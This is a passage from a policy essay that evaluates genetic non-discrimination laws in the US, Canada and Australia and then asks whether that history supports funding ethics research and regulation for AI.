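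Bloomberg Law reported in January 2020, citing legal scholars, that no one had won a suit alleging that an employer used genetic information to discriminate. This is compatible with the verdict because GINA bans requesting genetic information as well as acting on it. The two men won because Atlas Logistics had demanded their DNA. The results cleared them and the company did not punish them over the results, so they had no discrimination to prove.

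One other case may be an exception. A firefighter in Naples, Florida, sued after the city refused him workers' compensation for heart disease, allegedly because of his family history. In 2014 a federal court accepted that a worker who is already ill can bring a claim over family history. Areheart and Roberts count this as a success, but the ruling they describe was about whether he could bring such a claim, which did not require him to prove discrimination.

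In the closest the EEOC has come to a case about using genetic information, an employer allegedly sought out families with a costly inherited disorder, rather than avoiding them as GINA's sponsors had feared. Factor One Source Pharmacy sold expensive drugs for haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder. According to the EEOC, the company asked applicants whether they or their children had haemophilia so that it could hire those who did, then pressed them to buy their medicine from it, and fired or laid off those who refused. The company settled for $515,000 in 2024.

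### An accidental privacy law

Areheart and Roberts conclude from these cases that GINA works better as a privacy law than as a discrimination law. The workers who won had mostly objected to being asked for genetic information. In one Ohio case, a fire department required an annual physical with a questionnaire about family history of heart disease, and fired a firefighter who refused the physical. The department blamed the doctor for adding the question, but the court held that an employer is responsible for its agents. The regulations also require employers to tell their doctors not to collect family history.

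These workers did not need to prove what a manager was thinking. The EEOC has also obtained money for people whose only harm was being asked for genetic information. By contrast, law professor Matt Bodie points out in a 2020 review for Jotwell that the Pregnancy Discrimination Act does not stop employers from asking whether a worker is pregnant, which makes it easier to discriminate.

Bodie reads the study as arguing that the lack of litigation is evidence of GINA's success, because employers have learned to avoid genetic information. The favourable cases support the reading of GINA as a privacy law, but the shortage of cases doesn't, because there would also be few lawsuits if employers had never wanted the information.

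Courts have also been inconsistent about how much privacy GINA protects. The court in the warehouse case applied the act to a test that predicted nothing. But a Virginia court decided that a wife's multiple sclerosis was not genetic information about her husband, partly because it did not predict his own health, and an Alabama court dismissed a claim about a mother's HIV on similar grounds. The wife's case is simple because GINA does not count spouses as blood relatives. The Alabama decision is harder to reconcile with the text, which covers any disease in a parent. If other courts follow it, employers could legally ask some questions about relatives' health.

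The exception for voluntary wellness programmes is another weak point, because it is unclear how much an employer may pay workers to join. In 2016 the EEOC let employers reward workers and their spouses for sharing medical information, though not their own genetic information. The reward could be up to 30 percent of the cost of health cover. The next year a federal court found that the agency had not adequately explained why a reward of that size left the choice voluntary, and struck down the rules with effect from January 2019.

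Reading GINA as a privacy law also changes what counts as its success. Congress wanted people to take genetic tests without fear. A worker who no longer has to list her parents' illnesses on a form has gained privacy, but she may be no more willing to take a test.

### Who has heard of GINA

Hall and Rich studied patients' fear as well as insurers' conduct. In *Patients' fear of genetic discrimination by health insurers* (2000), they concluded that patients and clinicians feared health insurers far more than the insurers' behaviour justified, and that the state laws had not done much to reduce the fear. They were unsure how often this fear kept people from being tested.

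GINA had the advantage of being one national law that doctors could describe in a sentence. But few people heard about it. Areheart and Roberts collect the early surveys:

- In a nationally representative survey in 2011, 16 percent of Americans knew that the law existed.
- In an online survey of 295 people, 26 had heard of it and only ten understood what it covered.
- Of 1,699 people in a third survey, 54.3 percent had not heard of it. In the same survey, 60.5 percent worried about genetic discrimination in health insurance, and 28.6 percent about discrimination at work.
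- Of 401 family doctors, 54.5 percent had no knowledge of it.

Awareness of the law varied a good deal between the surveys, presumably because they reached different kinds of people, but it was never well above half. In the third survey, respondents worried most about health insurance, where GINA already banned the conduct they feared.

Low public awareness of GINA comes close to ruling out the claim that the law reassured the public directly, since people cannot be reassured by a law they have never heard of. It could still have reassured patients in the clinic, if a counsellor explained the protection to each of them when they were deciding. The survey of family doctors suggests that many patients would not have heard about it from their doctors either.

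More recent work has not reported much improvement. *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* (2024), a study of Australian life insurance, describes public awareness of the American protections as an ongoing challenge. *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients* (2025) reports that people still fear genetic discrimination despite the laws. Some of that fear is justified, because GINA does not cover life insurance. Learning exactly what the law covers could therefore make a patient less worried about health insurers but more worried about life insurers.

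The most direct measure would be the share of people who turn down a genetic test or a sequencing study because they fear discrimination. Before GINA, a Senate committee put this at about a third of those eligible for one testing programme, but some people who blamed insurance may just not have wanted to know the result. GINA, passed in 2008, covers health insurance but not life insurance, so a later survey about "discrimination" in general cannot show whether the law worked.

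Testing rates are a cruder measure. Areheart and Roberts found that medical genetic testing stayed largely flat in GINA's first decade. Sales of direct-to-consumer tests grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2017, while most Americans knew nothing about the law. Areheart and Roberts link the later growth in testing to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of home tests for disease risk in April 2017. Access to tests seems to have affected testing rates more than legal protection did.

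### Three explanations for one case

If very few people can show that they suffered genetic discrimination, the law may have stopped it, it may always have been rare, or it may be going undetected. The numbers below are invented to compare these three explanations. Suppose that each year in some state, 10,000 healthy people with a gene that raises their risk of disease apply for individual health insurance.

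| Explanation | Refusals without a law | Refusals with a law | Share that comes to light | Known cases with a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law deters insurers | 500 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| There was little threat | 10 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Insurers break the law unseen | 500 | 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 |

The law protects 490 people a year in the first row, protects nobody in the second, and fails 500 people in the third. An official who counts complaints sees one case in every row. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is therefore 1, and the count cannot help choose between them. Neither GINA's admirers nor its critics should rely on the small number of cases, as both have done.

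A market test in a state without a law would do much better. A researcher could submit 100 applications from invented carriers who are otherwise healthy, and 100 matching applications from people without the gene. If the first row is right, insurers in that state refuse 5 percent of carriers, and the chance that they accept all 100 carriers is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. If the second row is right, they refuse 0.1 percent, and the chance is about 90 percent. Seeing no refusals would favour the second explanation over the first by roughly 150 to one. Repeating the test in a state with a law would distinguish the first row from the third, because the test measures refusals directly instead of relying on applicants to find out why they were refused.

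A test of 100 applications could still miss a low refusal rate. If 3 percent of applications were refused, the test would find no refusals about one time in 20, but among 10,000 real applicants a year there would be 300 refusals.

Hall and Rich's work comes closest to this comparison, and it points towards the second row for health insurance in the 1990s, but the conclusion is weaker than 150 to one. If national insurers followed the strictest state's law everywhere, people in states without laws were partly protected too, and the comparison would understate how useful the laws were. Insurers may also have held back because they expected more laws. The finding also comes from years when few healthy people had been tested, so it does not show what insurers would do once millions had.

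GINA made the comparison harder to repeat because it left no state without a ban, but it still affected some employers more than others. When it passed, 16 states did not yet restrict employers' use of genetic information, so the federal law changed more there than in the rest. GINA also exempts private firms with fewer than 15 workers, under a definition of employer taken from the Civil Rights Act. A researcher could compare firms just above and just below that size in states with no law of their own. Complaints to the EEOC couldn't be used for this comparison, because nobody could file a GINA charge before the law passed or against an exempt firm. The share of employers whose medical forms ask about family history would be a better measure, since researchers can measure it with or without a law.

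Such a study is easier to plan before the rules change. The protocol *The Australian genetics and life insurance moratorium* describes a project that researchers set up to monitor Australia's moratorium on life insurers' use of genetic tests. GINA's study commission, even if it had met, would have reviewed the science of genetics rather than whether the act was working.

### What the Affordable Care Act changed

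The Affordable Care Act of 2010 soon made most of GINA's insurance title unnecessary. It barred health insurers from refusing people or excluding conditions because of their health, and from charging sick people more in the individual and small-group markets. These rules cover all medical information, so they protect a woman with a harmful BRCA1 variant both before and after she develops cancer. *The law of genetic privacy* calls this protection more comprehensive than GINA's, which covers only people without symptoms.

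The Affordable Care Act's main insurance rules took effect in January 2014, and GINA's insurance title had applied only since 2009. The title therefore had less than five years to make much difference, and even then it overlapped with state laws and HIPAA. It probably mattered most for people buying their own policies in the few states with weak laws or none. Evidence that health insurers have treated genetic carriers normally since 2014 does not show whether GINA worked, because the Affordable Care Act would produce the same result.

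Title I of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act is still partly useful because it bars health insurers from asking for genetic test results or family history. The Affordable Care Act made this information less valuable to insurers but did not make it private. Title I would also regain its original importance if Congress repealed the Affordable Care Act's rules or a court struck them down.

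The Affordable Care Act did less to change employers' incentives. A large firm that pays its workers' medical bills itself still saves money by not hiring someone who will need expensive treatment. Areheart and Roberts suggest that Congress probably included employment in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act only because so many Americans get their health insurance through a job, and that the employment provisions, though an afterthought, have become the most important part of the law.

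## Closing the gaps the first laws left

An American insurer can still refuse life, disability or long-term care coverage to a healthy person because of a gene variant, since GINA does not apply to these products. A test result is also more useful to life insurers than it was to health insurers in the 1990s, because life insurers set prices that may have to hold for decades. The industry argues, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say*, that companies are trying to predict 30 to 40 years ahead, and that risk factors help them do this more than current diagnoses do.

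### How often life insurers use test results

In *Genetic discrimination and life insurance*, Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard (2013) searched for all English-language studies of whether life insurers treat people worse because of their genes. They kept 33, published between 1991 and 2012, including the early American surveys. Fourteen concluded that such discrimination exists and is a concern, 16 that it exists but is rare, and three found no evidence of it. The studies were too small and too different to combine into a rate. Only eight described any process for validating their results, and most of the evidence concerned a few well-known conditions such as Huntington's disease. Joly and colleagues accepted that individual cases were real, but thought some might be insurers' mistakes rather than policy. They found it very hard to justify a law on this evidence alone.

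Most of the newer evidence used here comes from Australia, where life insurers could lawfully use genetic results. Tiller, Keogh and colleagues (2018), in *Genetics, Insurance and Professional Practice*, surveyed 87 genetic counsellors and clinical geneticists from Australia and New Zealand. Of the 73 who answered the question, 16 had dealt with a client who got a worse insurance outcome because of a test result. The survey counted professionals rather than patients, so it doesn't give the rate of such outcomes among patients either.

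Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (2024), an analysis of options for reform, cites figures from the Council of Australian Life Insurers (CALI), the industry's main body. In 2022, CALI's members made more than 200,000 underwriting decisions, of which 1,674 involved a disclosed genetic test. The test made no difference in 1,353 cases, helped the applicant in 231 and hurt the applicant in 90. Most of the 90 could still buy cover, at a higher price or with an exclusion. About one disclosed test in 20 led to worse terms. Australian Parliament's *Key issues*, part of a Senate committee's report, cites a higher figure of around one in ten, which a pension funds' association gave from 2021 industry research.

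These figures are better than any survey of applicants, because insurers know the reasons for their own decisions. But the figures leave out people who avoided the test or never applied. *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* (Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues, 2023) reports that 14 survey respondents said a financial adviser had told them they would not be able to get insurance. Anyone who didn't apply as a result would be missing from the insurers' count.

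### What a ban does to premiums

The main objection to a ban is adverse selection. If people who know they are at high risk can buy insurance at the ordinary price, they will buy more of it. Claims rise, the insurer raises its price, and some low-risk customers leave, which pushes the price up again.

Suppose 1,000 people buy ten-year policies that pay $500,000 on death. People without a harmful variant have a 1 percent chance of dying in that time, and carriers have a 5 percent chance. Ignoring interest, expenses and profit, the insurer breaks even when

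price = chance of death × payout

which gives $5,000 for a non-carrier and $25,000 for a carrier. Under a ban, everyone pays the same price for each $500,000 of cover. The numbers are invented.

| Carriers among the 1,000 buyers | Cover each carrier buys | Price per $500,000 of cover | Increase over the non-carrier price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500,000 | $5,200 | 4% |
| 10 | $1 million | $5,396 | 8% |
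| 10 | $2 million | $5,777 | 16% |
| 50 | $500,000 | $6,000 | 20% |
| 50 | $1 million | $6,905 | 38% |

If ten carriers each buy ordinary cover, no adverse selection occurs. Non-carriers each pay an extra $200 towards the carriers' claims, as they did before genetic tests existed, when insurers could not tell the two groups apart. Adverse selection starts when the carriers buy extra cover, but ten carriers are too few to start a spiral. Even if they buy $1 million each and a tenth of the non-carriers leave in response, the price rises only from $5,396 to $5,439.

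The danger grows with the number of people whose tests show a high risk. Australia's Actuaries Institute warned that a ban without a financial limit would probably raise premiums for everyone, citing the growing predictive power of genetic tests. Letting insurers use results for policies above a set size would deal with the carriers who buy $2 million of cover.

The argument also depends on carriers changing what insurance they buy but not how they look after their health. If surgery or screening cut their risk from 5 to 2 percent, the price with ten carriers buying $1 million each would be $5,099, lower than if they had never taken the test and had bought ordinary cover. Surgery or screening can reduce the risk of some inherited cancers, but nobody can yet prevent Huntington's disease. The British code on genetic testing, an agreement between insurers and the government, makes its only exception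 for Huntington's, allowing insurers to use a predictive test result for life cover above £500,000.

Some people already buy insurance before they take a genetic test. In the 2017 survey of genetics professionals, 70 of 74 discussed this option with clients at least sometimes, and only two agreed that it might amount to fraud. Clients who buy insurance first do not yet know their test result, though many know their family history.

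The Society of Actuaries (2018) modelled how a ban would affect claims in the United States. According to InsuranceNewsNet, the expected cost of claims on new policies would rise by 4 to 8 percent if applicants knew their test results and insurers knew only the family history, and by 5 to 10 percent if insurers knew neither. Letting insurers ask about family history therefore makes a ban somewhat cheaper, and Florida, Canada and Australia all allow it. But insurers can then still refuse people such as the untested child of a parent with Huntington's disease.

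### Florida and Canada

In July 2020, Florida extended its ban on health insurers' use of genetic information to life and long-term care insurers. *Use of Genetic Information* (2020), a Florida Senate staff analysis of the Senate version, describes a rule against cancelling, limiting or denying cover. Insurers testified against the bills, but the last Senate committee to vote approved the proposal 16 to 1, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Florida Bill To Ban Insurers’ Use Of Genetic Info*. The House sponsor, Chris Sprowls, was about to become speaker, so the bill had the support of the person with most control over the schedule, whereas GINA's supporters had for years faced opposition from those in control of it. *S.247 Report* (DePonte, 2022) says the main justification was concern about third parties using genetic information, not a record of Floridians losing cover.

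In April 2022, Florida was still the only state with significant restrictions on life insurers, according to *Genetic Testing Legislation Across States* (Rickard, 2022). Maine and Illinois had both started with bills on insurance underwriting in 2019 but ended with laws about companies that sell tests directly to consumers. In 2026, California's legislature took up a bill on life and disability insurers. The state's insurance commissioner sponsored it, a life insurers' association opposed it, and it passed its first committee 11–5, according to the California Assembly.

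Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 goes further by making it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test or disclose a result as a condition of any contract or service. The maximum penalty is a C$1 million fine and five years in prison. Life insurers opposed the bill and, while it was before Parliament, offered to stop using results for policies up to C$250,000. The government also opposed it, arguing that insurance contracts were a provincial matter, but many of the government's own members voted for the bill, and it passed the House of Commons 222–60.

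Quebec challenged the act, and the federal government took Quebec's side. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the act in July 2020 by five votes to four. The majority's two opinions both accepted that people were avoiding tests that could protect their health because they feared how others might use the results. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that Parliament could use the criminal law against a "reasoned apprehension of harm". Canadian legislators could therefore act before the harm was common. But a criminal law depends on police and prosecutors to enforce it, and an applicant who suspects an insurer of breaking the act cannot claim damages under it.

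### Australia pays for a test of its own moratorium

Australia tried self-regulation first. In 2018, a parliamentary committee recommended that life insurers stop using genetic test results. The monitoring project's *Study protocol* reports that the committee thought protecting consumers mattered more than any concern about adverse selection. The government did not respond, according to *Uninsurable because of a genetic test*, but the industry introduced its own moratorium in July 2019 and policed it itself. Insurers would not ask for or use results for death cover up to A$500,000, with lower limits for some other products.

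In June 2020 the government gave Monash University A$500,000 to find out whether the moratorium worked. For the project, called A-GLIMMER, researchers studied patients, health professionals, genetic researchers and the financial industry. In their patient survey, only 54 of 340 people had heard of the moratorium. Of the 151 who may have applied for life insurance, 53 reported difficulties, and 12 said these arose after the moratorium began. One was a 43-year-old woman with a BRCA2 variant who had never had cancer, had had her ovaries removed and had regular breast scans. An insurer refused her life cover without explanation.

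Tiller and colleagues recruited many respondents through patient groups and social media, so their survey has the same recruitment bias as the early American ones. Individual cases can still show that insurers broke their promise. The researchers reported finding such cases, including some in which insurers asked applicants about test results in breach of the moratorium, according to Insurance Business' *CALI responds to calls for ban on genetic test results*.

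The bias matters more for the claim that the moratorium had failed to reduce fear. The Treasury recorded that 39 percent of the health professionals surveyed had patients who delayed testing over life insurance, but that figure doesn't measure how many patients did. In a cancer charity's surveys, the share of people who gave life insurance as a reason for declining a test fell from 26 percent in 2018 to 13 percent in 2022, among those who declined one. Other studies cited to the Treasury found that only 4 to 6 percent of people named insurance as their main reason.

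LSJ's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers* reports that when the government presented its bill, a minister said more than half of those who dropped out of a Monash genetic testing study did so over insurance. In the Treasury's account of what appears to be the same study, 7,642 people had registered interest but not taken part. Of these, 591 answered a survey about why, and 338 gave insurance as one reason. That is 57 percent of those who answered, but only 4 percent of everyone who dropped out.

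### How much the study changed

The researchers published their final report in June 2023, and the government announced a total ban 15 months later, in September 2024. The study fails a hoop test as the source of the idea, because the parliamentary committee had recommended a ban two years before the project began. It could still have influenced the government's decision. It passes a hoop test for that claim because the report preceded the decision and Australian Treasury's *Consultation open on the use of genetic testing results in life insurance* (2023) named it in November 2023.

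Government documents also provide strong evidence that the study influenced the ban. The Office of Impact Analysis states in *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (2024) that a total ban "would reflect the recommendations" of the report. In defining the problem, the Treasury's analysis also relied on the study's finding that the moratorium was largely ineffective. Officials wrote these documents while the decision was being made, so they are better evidence than Slaughter's recollection, 18 years later, of GINA's origins. They are not conclusive, because governments often cite research to support what they already want to do. The announcement of the ban, Australian Treasury's *Total ban on the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2024), doesn't name the study. It credits a decade of campaigning and more than 1,000 submissions, 97 percent of which favoured a total ban.

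The research is hard to separate from the campaign because Jane Tiller, the lawyer and genetic counsellor who led much of the work, took part in both. Josh Burns, a Labor member of parliament, told the House of Representatives about a roundtable held with Tiller and the responsible minister the year before the announcement (Burns, in *Total ban on the use of adverse genetic testing results*). Tiller also stood beside Burns and the minister at the announcement.

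The study had less influence on the text of the law. The A-GLIMMER Project's *Final Stakeholder Report of the Australian Genetics and Life Insurance Moratorium* asked the government to put the ban in the Disability Discrimination Act and have the Australian Human Rights Commission enforce it. Parliament instead put the main ban in insurance law, under the financial regulator, and made only a supporting change to the disability act. The commission itself had told the Treasury that a financial regulator would be better suited to the job.

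Two other causes could explain the date. Labor won the federal election of May 2022, replacing the government that had left the 2018 recommendation unanswered. Insurers also did not oppose a ban. CALI told the Treasury in October 2025 that it had "consistently supported, and advocated for" a legislated ban (CALI's *Treasury Laws Amendment Draft legislation 2025* (2025)). With 90 adverse decisions a year, its members had little to lose. The study deserves less credit if insurers already supported a ban before the report came out, and more if they began supporting one afterwards because the report had made the moratorium hard to defend. Insurers' statements from before June 2023 would help settle this.

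The study probably brought the ban forward (moderate confidence), because it made it hard to argue that the moratorium was enough. ELSI research had the opposite record with GINA, supplying wording but hardly affecting when it passed. The Australian researchers were testing a rule already in operation, and they reported to the government that could replace it.

### What the Australian ban covers

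Parliament passed the ban on 1 April 2026, and it came into force on 8 October. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) enforces it, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million (Cueto, 2026, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*). Applicants can also complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free ombudsman service. The ban has been in force for only two months, so it is too early to judge its effect.

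Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) addresses several problems that weakened GINA. An insurer breaks the law if it bases a decision on a risk assessment for which someone requested or used protected genetic information, even if the information did not affect the outcome. ASIC therefore need not prove what an underwriter was thinking. The insurer is liable even if it hired another company to assess the risk. Asking for a kind of record that includes genetic results also counts as asking for the results. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that this should stop insurers from requesting an applicant's full medical file, which is how American employers often received family histories.

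Applicants may volunteer a favourable result, but the insurer needs written consent to use it and cannot use it to their disadvantage. Insurers may still ask which diseases doctors have diagnosed in an applicant's relatives. Tiller wanted to limit this to parents, siblings and children, and to stop insurers from guessing a test result from someone's medical care, such as frequent breast scans. Parliament adopted neither change. The ban also doesn't remove higher premiums from existing policies, so people who disclosed a bad result years ago may still be paying more. Financial advisers had the opposite complaint, that the law sets no limit on how much cover a person with a bad result can buy.

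### Illinois and fixed damages

Illinois approached enforcement differently. Its Genetic Information Privacy Act of 1998, which legislators later amended to follow GINA's employment rules, forbids employers to ask for genetic information, including family history, as a condition of a job. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can go straight to court and recover $2,500 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees.

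GINA leaves workers to show what a violation cost them, which is hard for somebody who had to list her parents' illnesses on a form but got the job anyway. Illinois sets fixed damages, so she does not have to put a figure on her loss. At Illinois rates, one violation for each of the 498 people asked about relatives in the Dollar General case would have cost the company between $1.2 million and $7.5 million, more than the $1 million it paid to settle the whole suit.

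For about 25 years hardly anyone used the Illinois act against employers. Then, in 2023, workers and applicants filed dozens of suits, most of them over family-history questions in medical examinations for new recruits. The EEOC brought 12 GINA suits nationwide in a decade, and federal courts ruled on only 48 GINA cases with a factually supported claim between 2009 and 2018. The comparison is rough because many new suits settle or fail before any ruling, but Illinois has only about 4 percent of the American population.

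The damages had been available for years, so they cannot explain the timing. The most likely trigger was litigation over another Illinois privacy law, which covers fingerprints and face scans and also uses the word "aggrieved". In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that people could sue under that law without showing any harm beyond the violation. Law firms built a business on such cases and later turned to the genetic act.

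Employers object that the damages are disproportionate to the harm, since most plaintiffs do not claim that anyone used their answers against them. A company that asked 1,000 applicants such questions could owe $15 million, and may settle a weak case to avoid that risk. The total could be higher if each question counts as a separate violation. Illinois legislators limited repeat damages under the fingerprint law in 2024 but did not change the genetic act. Employers also argue that outside clinics wrote the forms, that doctors ask about family heart disease to protect people in physically demanding jobs, and that the act excuses inadvertent requests.

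The objection about proportion is strong, and a per-person cap would meet it without removing the right to sue. The argument about clinics is weaker, because employers choose the clinics and can tell them what not to ask. If the allegations are accurate, employers were still asking about relatives' illnesses 15 years after GINA banned it, and the federal complaint figures had given little sign of this. The suits are not evidence that employers often act on the answers.

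### Which features went with use

| Law | Who can start a case | What the offender may pay | Scheduled check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GINA, health insurance | Mainly federal agencies | Penalties under older insurance laws | None |
| GINA, employment | The worker, after a charge to the EEOC | Losses the worker proves, plus capped damages | A commission that never met |
| Illinois act | The person affected | $2,500 or $15,000 per violation, or actual losses | None |
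| Canadian act | Prosecutors | A fine of up to C$1 million, or prison | None |
| Australian ban | ASIC, with an ombudsman for complaints | Up to A$1.65 million | Every five years |

Illinois is the only one of these places where private suits became common relative to population. A direct right to sue and fixed damages made small claims worth a lawyer's time, but hardly anyone used the act until a court ruled that plaintiffs need not show harm beyond the violation itself. The effects of these three factors cannot be separated using one state's experience. A drafter who wants people to use a law from the start could include a direct right to sue, set fixed damages, and state that plaintiffs need only prove a violation.

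In Australia, monitoring produced no cases against insurers, but it gave the government grounds to replace a weak rule within seven years of its introduction. The new ban keeps some monitoring by requiring the minister to order a review after every fifth anniversary and present the report to Parliament. The reviewers must consider whether the ban gives people "reasonable certainty" about how insurers use their information, and look for unintended consequences. The Human Rights Commission also wanted them to consider whether the ban was eliminating discrimination, but Parliament did not add that requirement. The first review is due after October 2031. Researchers who want to compare insurers' decisions before and after the ban will need the industry's records from before October 2026.

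## Judging whether the genetic case carries over to AI

Anyone who cites GINA as a reason to fund AI ethics research relies on three premises:

- Ethics research helped bring about binding law on genetic discrimination before the harm was common.
- The conditions that made this possible are known.
- AI meets those conditions, or governments can change things so that it does.

The genetic record supports only a weak version of the opening premise. The ELSI programme's advisers supplied wording for the first bill, but an election and a handful of people in Congress decided when GINA passed. This suggests that ethics researchers could help legislators who already want to act on AI write a better bill, but there is little reason to think their research would persuade legislators who don't. The Australian study of life insurers probably did hasten a ban, but AI researchers can do a similar study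 only where there is already a rule to test.

### Nelson's proposal and the replies

*An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025) starts with harms from the summer of 2025. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide. A man reportedly needed hospital treatment because he had started eating sodium bromide on ChatGPT's suggestion. Police reportedly held Trevis Williams in jail for over two days because facial recognition software had misidentified him, although location data put him miles from the crime. Nelson concedes that nobody has comprehensive data on how often AI fails.

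Nelson's proposal is less anticipatory than ELSI, the program it is modeled on. ELSI's founders were preparing for genetic tests that mostly did not exist yet, while Nelson wants researchers to catch up with AI products that people already use.

In Nelson and Green, Nelson connects the proposal to alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and checking that they do. Nelson calls the current version "thin" because it treats alignment as a narrow technical problem. For example, developers may have tested whether a chatbot's answers were reliable without asking what would happen when lonely teenagers used it as a friend or therapist. A "thick" version would bring in social scientists and the public before release.

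Nelson cites the reaction to gene-edited babies, rather than GINA, as the main evidence that ELSI worked. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. Nelson says that ethics research did not stop him, but that scientists around the world condemned the experiment almost at once because they had discussed such cases for years. By contrast, when a young person dies after long conversations with a chatbot, people still argue about whether the chatbot was at fault.

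Years of discussion probably sped up the condemnation, but ELSI can claim only part of the credit, because many countries had already banned heritable gene editing and an international summit of scientists had called it irresponsible in 2015. The condemnation also had no legal force. A Chinese court jailed He Jiankui in 2019 for practising medicine illegally. Nobody doubted that He Jiankui had edited the embryos, whereas people disagree about what caused a suicide, and more discussion would not remove that difference between the two cases.

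Nelson thinks governance and regulation are necessary but doubts that the United States will pass them, and she appeals to companies' interest in their reputations. She does not promise that an AI version of ELSI would produce laws, so GINA is weak support for her proposal, and a failure to produce statutes would not refute it.

Making Science Public welcomes the proposal but objects that private companies control AI and develop it fast, and that its most important design decisions are mathematical. People at a town meeting can discuss gene editing as a kind of snipping, but they would struggle to discuss the optimisation process that sets a language model's priorities. This mathematical difficulty matters less for law than for public participation. Congress did not need to understand DNA sequencing to forbid insurers to use the results, and it would not need to understand facial recognition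 models to forbid arrests based on a match alone. It would need much more technical knowledge to regulate how companies train models.

Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) object in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* that AI ethics has mostly produced guidelines without consequences, whereas they regard bioethics as a success because its debates led to laws. They cite an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, in which a professional code of ethics had no detectable effect on decisions. Following the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, they trace the difference between the two fields to three things medicine has and software development lacks: a shared goal of restoring health, a long ethical tradition, and the power to take away a doctor's licence.

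The experiment is good evidence against relying on voluntary codes. Mittelstadt's comparison is less relevant to genetic discrimination, because GINA restricted insurers and employers even though they had no common ethical tradition either. Corrêa and colleagues also recommend regulation, so they disagree more with companies that offer principles in place of law than with Nelson.

### Two other technologies

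Even in genetics, ELSI's impact on policy "remains controversial", according to *Invigorating ELSI* (2025), published in the programme's 35th year. One way to find out which conditions mattered is to look at technologies that had only some of them.

Britain limited embryo research before anyone could break the limit. After the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point a groove called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. Laboratories first grew embryos for 12 or 13 days in 2016.

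The committee deserves more credit for this law than ELSI does for GINA, because the statute adopted both its 14-day limit and its proposal for a licensing authority. But scientists also had a strong reason to support the limit. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill by Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research altogether. The bill ran out of time, and researchers, patients and sympathetic politicians spent the next five years campaigning for regulated research as the alternative. Even a clear recommendation needed a government willing to introduce a bill. An American ethics board had recommended the same limit in 1979, but Congress never enacted it.

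Ethics research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a few billionths of a metre, was closer to ELSI in form. Research funders in the United States and elsewhere had come to treat ELSI as a template, according to *From reading to writing genomes*. In 2003 Congress passed a nanotechnology research act requiring the federal programme to consider ethical, legal and social concerns. Two years later the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded two university centres to study them.

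The binding rules that followed responded mainly to research on toxicity. The Environmental Protection Agency used a 1976 chemicals law to restrict particular materials, such as some carbon nanotubes. In January 2017 it also required companies to report the nanoscale substances they made and what they knew about the hazards. Congress passed no law against the social harms that the centres studied, such as new forms of surveillance or unequal access to enhancement. That need not count as a failure, since few of those harms appeared.

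Britain passed its embryo research law without an ELSI-style research budget, while the United States had such research on nanotechnology but passed no comparable law. A dedicated budget is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. For both genetic discrimination and embryo research, legislators could name the forbidden act in a sentence, and many of the technology's supporters expected to gain from the law. Three cases cannot prove that these two conditions were decisive, but both are more plausible explanations than the funding.

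### Rules on using AI and rules on building it

GINA restricted insurers and employers, not the makers of genetic tests. An AI law could likewise restrict organizations that use AI, such as a police force that arrests someone because of a facial recognition match. It could also restrict frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The genetic case is a much better guide to laws on using AI than to laws on frontier developers.

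| Condition | Genetic discrimination | AI used to make decisions about people | Building frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the technology | Largely government | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
| Whom the law restricts | Insurers and employers | Users such as employers and police | The developers themselves |
| Do developers gain from the law? | Yes, through public confidence | Partly, though they may lose sales | Partly, but they also bear the limits |
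| Can a law name the act? | Yes | Often | For some risks |
| Evidence of harm when debate began | A few dozen reported cases | Documented cases, no reliable rate | Some incidents, with the worst harms forecast |

Congress could reserve 5 percent of the genome budget for ethics because it controlled that budget. It does not control what companies spend on training models, so funding ethics research on AI would require a levy, a condition attached to public contracts, or money from general taxation. One existing public route is the research ethics section of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The NSF asked for advice on that section in August 2024, and Guston and Daemmrich (2025) answered in *NSF CHIPS and Science Act Request for Information Response* that the formal meaning of "risk" is too narrow for the ethical and social questions involved. Guston had directed one of the two nanotechnology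 centres. Even if read broadly, the section would not cover models that companies train with their own money.

Companies' incentives are harder to judge. Nelson argues that AI companies need public trust because distrust will limit adoption of their products. She adds that some companies privately want common rules so that a careless competitor cannot undercut them. Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September the leaders of frontier AI companies publicly called for pacing AI development and promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

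Genetic testing companies had an easier choice than AI developers do, since GINA would bring them customers while restricting insurers and employers. A frontier developer that supports a limit on training would have to obey it, and may fall behind a rival that does not. A developer's public support for pacing is evidence of what its leaders want, but they give up little until a binding rule exists. Developers' support for restrictions on their customers would be closer to the genetic case.

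### Harms already seen and harms still forecast

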